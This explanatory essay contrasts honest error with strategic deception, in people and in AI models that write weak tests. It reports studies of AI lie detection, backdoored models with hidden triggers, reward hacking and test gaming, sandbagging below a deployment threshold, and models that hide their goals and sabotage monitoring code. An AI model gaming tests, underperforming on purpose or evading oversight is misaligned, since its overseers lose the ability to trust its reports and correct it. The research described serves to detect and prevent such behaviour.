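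Asad and colleagues asked models how likely each of their answers was to be correct (*belief*) and how firmly they could defend it if challenged (*commitment*). The model reports both numbers, so this "belief" still doesn't directly measure b. If the model is sincere, the two should be close together. When Qwen3-32B was told to give a false answer that seemed honest, its deceptive answers averaged 0.44 for commitment and 0.07 for belief. When it was also told to report the highest confidence it could justify, commitment rose to 0.85 and belief stayed low, at 0.05.

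When people compared two deceptive answers to the same prompt, they said they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment 78% of the time. Low belief was more useful than commitment for detecting deception. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, its detection scores reached 0.99 when the researchers had requested falsehoods and 0.89 when they hadn't. The 0.99 is somewhat inflated because it partly reflects differences between the instructions. In one case where nobody had requested a falsehood, the score for the model GLM was only 0.72.

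When Qwen and GLM were shown their earlier answers again in fresh conversations, they gave the deceptive answers an average belief of 0.16 to 0.56, depending on the model and benchmark, and the others 0.77 to 0.81. The original prompt alone therefore doesn't explain the low belief.

For the shop's tests, investigators could ask the model how likely the suite is to catch a fault in the discount rule and how firmly it would defend the suite to a reviewer. The mistaken model should give high answers to both questions, while the gaming model may give a low answer to the first and a high answer to the second. This study did not test the method on code.

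The method failed on some models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions wrongly whenever the message contained a hidden trigger, such as a woman's name. Two of these models rated their false answers as 84% and 87% likely to be correct. For one of the two, no confidence measure separated false answers from true ones better than chance. Asad and colleagues write that these models behave as though they believe the false answers they were trained to give.

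### What a lie detector can't find

A lie detector for AI looks for a difference between what a model reports and what it believes. To test one, researchers need examples they know to be lies and others they know to be honest, and Smith and colleagues argue that we don't have enough reliable ones. If a model might have been role-playing or might have changed its mind, researchers can't be sure the example is labeled correctly.

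Chain of thought can supply some labels, but only for lies that the model writes about. If researchers count every other case as honest, they can't tell whether a detector picks up deception in general or only the deception that the model writes about. The labels in Asad and colleagues' main experiments have this weakness, because another AI decided which answers were deceptive partly by reading the reasoning.

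In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried to build better examples. They trained 13 models to hide something, and checked the models' reasoning to confirm that each believed the opposite of what it said. One model believed its user was a woman. It used feminine word endings when translating her sentences into French, but denied knowing her gender when asked.

Researchers tested four lie detectors. Three used the model's internal activity or the probabilities it gave to possible answers. These three typically scored between 0.81 and 0.85 on lies that models were prompted to tell, where 0.5 is chance, but only between 0.50 and 0.65 on lies that models were trained to tell. The fourth, an AI that read the chain of thought, still scored 0.82 on the trained lies, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed that they were lying.

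Cooney and colleagues admit that their method is somewhat circular. Proving that a model holds a hidden belief is already a form of lie detection, so their collection can include only lies that somebody was able to detect, and it may leave out the ones that matter most.

Even a perfect lie detector would miss the trained habit described earlier. Suppose a third model wrote the shop's tests, having learned during training to prefer tests that pass. It read the specification correctly and, if asked, will answer that an order of 100 costs 90. But it didn't think of that order when it wrote the tests, and it believes they are adequate. When it reports that all tests pass, its reporting gap is zero, so there is no lie to detect.

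Smith and colleagues compare behaviour like this to a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may only have learned that whining opens the door, without any thought about what its owner believes. They suggest watching what it does when the owner is obviously sceptical. A dog trying to fool its owner might give up or try something else, while a dog with a habit may just keep whining. Likewise, a model that writes easy tests out of habit may keep writing them after the investigators announce that those tests no longer affect its reward, and so look just like a model that is mistaken.

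Investigators could distinguish the mistaken model from the habitual one by asking what an order of 100 should cost. The mistaken model would answer 100 and the habitual model 90. The gaming model would probably also answer 90, so habit becomes the most likely explanation only if the model gives the correct price and its behavior doesn't respond to the reward.

Some models may be able to report their own habits. *Emergently Misaligned Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness* (2026) studied models that had become broadly harmful as a side effect of further training. These models rated themselves as more harmful, and their ratings changed back after retraining, although nobody had shown them examples of their behaviour. A slight preference for easy tests may be much harder for a model to notice than a general turn towards harmful behaviour. If the model can't report the habit, investigators will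 have to check over many tasks whether the tests tend to leave out the cases where the code is most likely to fail.

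## Which remedies suit which kind of error?

If the shop's model misread "100 or more", a clearer specification should help. If it was gaming the reward, the shop has to change how it rewards weak tests. The same distinction largely applies to remedies for people.

### Students who don't learn from their marks

Ana needs information about how well she does. A long run of marked exams should supply it, but students may not use it. Foster, Was and colleagues (2017), in *Even after Thirteen Class Exams, Students Are Still Overconfident*, followed students through 13 exams in an educational psychology course. The students were overconfident, and their overconfidence did not decline. Their previous mark would have predicted the next one with little bias, but their predictions were unrelated to their previous marks.

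A conference poster by Karaca, Geraci and colleagues (2022) similarly reports that calibration and confidence both stayed stable over a semester. *Exam Overconfidence and Exam Performance Over Time* found that overconfidence may fall somewhat, but it covered 71 students and only two exams.

Direct training in self-assessment has helped a little. In *The impact of an online tool for monitoring and regulating learning*, an exercise that showed students their own overconfidence kept them from being overconfident in their next prediction, but it didn't raise their marks. Poor performers still finished the course overconfident. The Learning Scientists' *Can Students Accurately Evaluate their own Test Performance?* describes a class that made accurate self-evaluation a major focus. The weaker students in that class also stayed too optimistic, and they didn't study more after a bad first exam.

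So marks alone seem to be a poor remedy, even for honest error. Ana may blame each 50 on a bad day. *Metacognitive errors in the classroom* (Geraci, Kurpad and colleagues, 2022) suggests that weak students' marks also vary more from exam to exam, which makes their record harder to use. Miller and Geraci's weaker students did improve when their feedback became more concrete, so the form of the feedback probably matters. The teacher could also correct Ana's prediction for her, without persuading her to change it.

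### Forecasting from similar projects

Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, recommend a correction of this kind for planners. In *reference class forecasting*, a planner sets aside the details of the new project and looks at what happened to similar ones:

1. Collect a set of comparable finished projects.
2. Work out how their costs were distributed.
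3. Guess where the new project falls in that distribution.
4. Estimate how closely such guesses have matched real costs in the past.
5. Move the guess towards the average, and move it further if past guesses were unreliable.

Suppose a planner expects a railway to cost $4 billion, similar railways cost $7 billion on average, and guesses correlate with real costs at 0.6. The corrected forecast, in billions, is

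7 + 0.6 × (4 − 7) = 5.2

This is the weighted average from Moore and Healy's quiz model, with a weight of 0.4 on the prior expectation. A teacher could do the same for Ana. If her marks average 50, she predicts 80, and students' predictions correlate with their marks at 0.3, the corrected prediction is 50 + 0.3 × 30 = 59. (Using the correlation this way assumes that guesses and results are equally spread out.)

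Reference class forecasting was first used in practice in Edinburgh in 2004. The promoters of a second tram line put its base cost at £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £319 million. Reviewers then looked at the overruns of 46 comparable rail projects and concluded that a budget of £357 million had an even chance of being enough, and that £400 million would cut the risk of an overrun to 20%.

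The reviewers didn't need to know whether the promoters were mistaken or lying, because the correction came from the actual costs of earlier projects. The correction should also account for the selection effect that Eliasson and Fosgerau described, as long as the earlier projects had to win approval in a similar way.

However, the reviewers started from the promoters' own base cost. A promoter who expects them to add 40% can submit £182 million instead of £255 million, and the correction will bring the figure back to £255 million. In *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, Park asks whether a method designed for honest mistakes can work under strong political pressure. Flyvbjerg's team therefore pairs the method with measures against lying, such as making promoters pay part of any overrun.

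The Sydney Opera House probably needed both remedies. Its initial budget was 7 million Australian dollars, and it cost 102 million. According to the architect's son, Kim Utzon, politicians had publicised a budget only an eighth the size of the real one. That would put the real estimate at about 56 million, so the politicians understated it by about 49 million, and the estimate itself was about 46 million too low. This is one family's account, and people had blamed the architect for the overrun. But if it's right, publishing the real estimate would still have left the budget about 46 million short, and better forecasting wouldn't have stopped the politicians from announcing 7 million.

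### Paying for an honest target

Farah, the sales manager, proposed a target of 90 although she expected to sell 100, because her bonus depended on meeting the target. Weitzman (1976), in *The new Soviet incentive model*, analysed a Soviet reform that tried to remove this temptation. Managers chose their own targets under a bonus formula with three rates:

- α for each unit sold above the target
- β for each unit of the target itself
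- γ, as a deduction, for each unit of shortfall

The formula works if α < β < γ. Suppose the rates are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and Farah knows she can sell exactly 100 machines.

| Target | Paid for the target | Adjustment | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 24 | +4 | 28 |
| 100 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 120 | 36 | −10 | 26 |

Raising the target by one machine earns her 0.3. It also makes her give up 0.2 if the target is below 100 but costs her 0.5 if it is above 100, so she does best by telling the truth.

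If she isn't sure what she can sell, her best target is one that she will meet with probability

(γ − β) / (γ − α) = 0.2 / 0.3 = 2/3

Suppose her sales are equally likely to land anywhere from 70 to 130. She will then declare 90, the same number as before, but head office can now interpret it as a figure she has a two-in-three chance of reaching. If head office lowered γ to 0.4, she would declare 100, which she has a one-in-two chance of reaching. The formula is therefore a proper scoring rule for a percentile of her beliefs.

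Weitzman's result assumes that Farah wants the largest average bonus and considers only the present period. If she dislikes risk, she will declare less. The bigger problem is the ratchet effect, which still gives managers a reason to hold back. To weaken this incentive, the Soviet rules fixed the rates and tentative targets for five years at a time. Weitzman thought this would reduce the problem but not remove it, and analysed the ratchet effect separately in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980). In lecture slides, Grigoriadis says the scheme didn't work in practice because of the ratchet effect.

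The scheme also does nothing to correct honest error. If Farah sincerely expects to sell 120 and can sell only 100, she declares 120 and loses 4 in bonus for reporting what she believed. Several lost bonuses might teach her to aim lower, but they might not, since students have stayed overconfident through 13 exams.

If Ben is sincere, paying him for accuracy comes too late, because he already believes his prediction of 80. His teacher could instead collect the predictions before mentioning the advanced class. She could also choose at random which of his answers he gets to check, so that he can't pick the flattering ones.

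### Two models with opposed rewards

A model that earns points for passing its own tests can do better with a trivial test than with a rigorous one. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, remove that payoff by training one model to write code and another to write tests, with opposed rewards. Training on a task goes like this:

1. The code model writes several solutions.
2. The test model reads the task and each solution, and writes sets of five tests meant to break it.
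3. The system runs the tests on a known correct solution. It discards tests that crash or repeat earlier ones, and corrects any wrong expected results.
4. The code model's reward is the share of tests that its solution passes.
5. The test model's reward is ½V + ½(1 − P), where V is the share of its tests that were valid as written and P is the share that the solution passed.

The system also keeps a "Mistake Book" of tests that earlier solutions failed. Once the book has entries for a task, the code model must also pass those tests, and the test model earns a higher reward if its new tests are harder than the old ones.

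Suppose the code model submits the faulty discount function. If the test model writes five correct tests and none uses an order of exactly 100, the test model gets 0.5 and the code model gets 1. If one of the five correctly gives 90 as the price of an order of 100, the test model gets 0.6 and the code model gets 0.8. If that test gives the price as 100 instead, it counts as invalid, but the system corrects the price to 90 and the function then fails the test. The test model gets 0.5, the same as if it had not tested an order of 100.

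Wang and colleagues compared this with training on human-written tests and with training a single model to do both jobs. The table gives average scores on three coding benchmarks for models of three sizes, measured in billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

| Size | Before training | Human-written tests | One model for both jobs | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 51.2 | 56.2 | 55.9 | 57.0 |
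| 3 | 60.8 | 65.1 | 64.7 | 66.2 |
| 7 | 68.4 | 70.4 | 70.4 | 70.7 |

Code-A1 came first at every size, but its lead at the largest was only about 0.3 points, which is probably too little to mean much. With five tests per function, its separate test model wrote valid tests more often than the single model did at all three sizes, but those tests killed slightly fewer mutants (53.1% against 55.6% at the largest size).

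The comparison may also understate the value of separation. The researchers hid the single model's code from it while it wrote tests, to prevent it from writing weak tests that its code would pass. Nobody measured how weak the tests would have been without that precaution.

Letting the separate test model see the code helped here. When the researchers hid it, the smallest code model's score fell from 57.0 to 55.0. Konstantinou and colleagues, by contrast, found that models wrote worse tests after seeing faulty code. The difference probably comes from the reward for breaking the code and from the known solution, which keeps the test model from assuming the code is correct.

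Relying on that known solution is also the main limitation, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. If the solution had the discount fault too, the system would change a right answer of 90 to a wrong answer of 100. The opposed rewards address gaming and habits learned from rewards, but only the known solution can catch an honest misreading that both models share. The shop has no such solution for its new code, so at most it could use a test model trained this way on other tasks.

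### Rewarding a confession

A developer can also keep the task reward unchanged and reward honesty separately. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed them, and any doubts. Another model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that gamed a test can therefore keep the reward for its answer and get an additional reward for admitting what it did.

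In one example, a model was asked to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It got the counts wrong but wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which could fool a grader that was bad at counting. It wrote in its confession that it had not complied.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model has less reason to game its confession than its task, because telling the truth is usually easier. Suppose an honest solution to a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing and a hack has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Hacking then earns more reward on average. But when the model confesses, it can show how it hacked the test, which is easy for a judge to check. Even if a false denial would fool the judge half the time, admitting the hack earns more reward on average whenever the judge accepts a true admission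 more than half the time.

An experiment with a weak judge supports this. The model learned to fool the judge in its main answers, but its confessions to the same judge became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly every failure.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model failed to comply and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. Under OpenAI's definition, this seems to be a share of all answers, so the share of failures that went unconfessed would be higher. For example, if the model had failed to comply in 40% of answers, it would have failed to confess to 11% of those failures.

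Almost all the missed confessions happened because the model misinterpreted the instructions or hadn't detected its mistake. Confessions therefore suit a model that is gaming the task better than one that is mistaken. For example, a model that wrongly treats the discount as starting above 100 can't report an error it hasn't detected.

Models that game tests often have something to confess. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), agents' reasoning recognised the conflict between a test and the specification in 454 of 467 cheating episodes. The agents in *Truthgate* (2026) cheated on impossible tasks and mentioned it only when asked, and adding one sentence to their instructions changed how often they cheated.

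The argument for confessions is weaker when the judge can't check the admission. If the judge misses that the shop's tests skip an order of 100, it may rate "the tests are thorough" as highly as the truth. Training also seemed to make confessions worse on one evaluation, in which developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50%. The model often admitted to giving wrong answers but didn't say outright that it was trying to stay below that limit. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model might confess honestly only to what people think to ask about.

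Training in admitting small errors may carry over to larger ones. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) reports that models trained to admit factual mistakes also admitted to hidden objectives when questioned. Questioning them identified hidden objectives with a score of 0.98 out of 1, compared with 0 for the untrained model. However, the researchers had given the models those objectives as clear instructions, which are easier to report than a habit the model doesn't recognise.

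Confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it, so developers may prefer to punish cheating directly. That can harm honest work if the detector makes mistakes. Suppose working code earns 1 point, detected cheating costs 10, and the detector wrongly flags 15% of honest solutions. An honest solution that works then earns 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 points on average, so the model does better by submitting nothing. Something like this seems to have happened in *HACKTRACE* (2026), where some models stopped submitting solutions under a heavy penalty based on one kind of detector. The decline didn't appear with a version of that detector refitted on more complete labels.

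### Checks that work without a diagnosis

The shop can do a lot about weak tests without knowing why they are weak. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) proposes that the agent's own tests should never be enough to justify releasing its code. A separate verifier writes tests from the specification before it sees the code, then reads the code and adds more. The agent learns which inputs its code failed on and which requirement the code violated, but never sees the tests, so it can't tailor its code to them.

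Having a fresh reader write the tests addresses several causes of error at once. The reader may not repeat the agent's misreading, gains nothing from an easy test, and can think of cases that didn't occur to the agent.

Sion and April tried the idea on three small services with 46 planted faults. The agent's own tests caught 85.1% of the faults on average, while tests from a verifier running the same model in a fresh conversation caught 95.4%. The verifier's tests did better on eleven faults, the agent's did better on one, and the two did equally well on the other 34.

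The agent's code was correct every time, but its tests didn't cover everything the code got right. The agent had not misread the specification or gamed the tests. In one service, for instance, it correctly tied a safeguard against duplicate payments to the user's account but never tested that. In every run, its tests missed a planted fault that tied the safeguard to a single login session instead.

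A verifier model from another company caught 85.1% of the faults, no more than the agent's own tests. The study tried only one such model, which may have been a weaker tester, so others might still help.

Independent tests can be wrong too. Between 0.7% and 2.3% of the verifiers' tests rejected correct behaviour. Even at that rate, blocking release after any failed test would have stopped a correct program in 8 of 15 runs with the best verifier. (The original count was 14, mostly because the researchers' own software couldn't run some of the tests.) A person therefore has to look at the disputed tests.

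The shop can also score a set of tests by the share of planted faults it catches. If pay depends on that score, a set that skips the boundary loses points whether the cause was confusion, habit or calculation. As with mutation scores, though, the shop has to plant the faults in code it has good reason to trust.

All these checks need evidence that the agent can't alter. *Truthgate* points out that an AI judge is only as trustworthy as the agent if it reads material the agent can edit. In that study, simple automatic checks of a protected record caught about half the cheating, including some that no transcript showed.

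### When the cause still matters

If the shop only has to decide whether to release this discount function, it doesn't need to know whether the error was honest or strategic. A hidden test with an order of 100 will fail, and the shop can send the code back. Edinburgh could likewise raise its tram budget without accusing anyone of dishonesty.

The cause of the error matters more when the shop decides what else the model may do. A mistaken model is likely to fail mainly where instructions are ambiguous or the task is too hard, so better specifications will help with its other work. A model that games its assessments is likely to fail wherever looking good is easier than doing good work, including on jobs with no hidden tests, such as summarising customer complaints.

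Gaming may also spread to other behavior. According to The Decoder, models in Anthropic's experiments that had learned to game rewards went on to hide their goals and sabotage code meant to monitor them. Anthropic's remedy, called *inoculation prompting*, is to tell the model during training that cheating is allowed, so that it doesn't learn to deceive more generally when it exploits a loophole. This remedy makes sense only for gaming, since permission to cheat wouldn't help a model that had misread "100 or more".

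Diagnosing the error is therefore worth the effort when the same model will do work that nobody can check well. Hidden tests can protect the shop's prices even if the shop never learns why the model skipped the boundary case, but they can't show whether the model's next summary of complaints is trustworthy.
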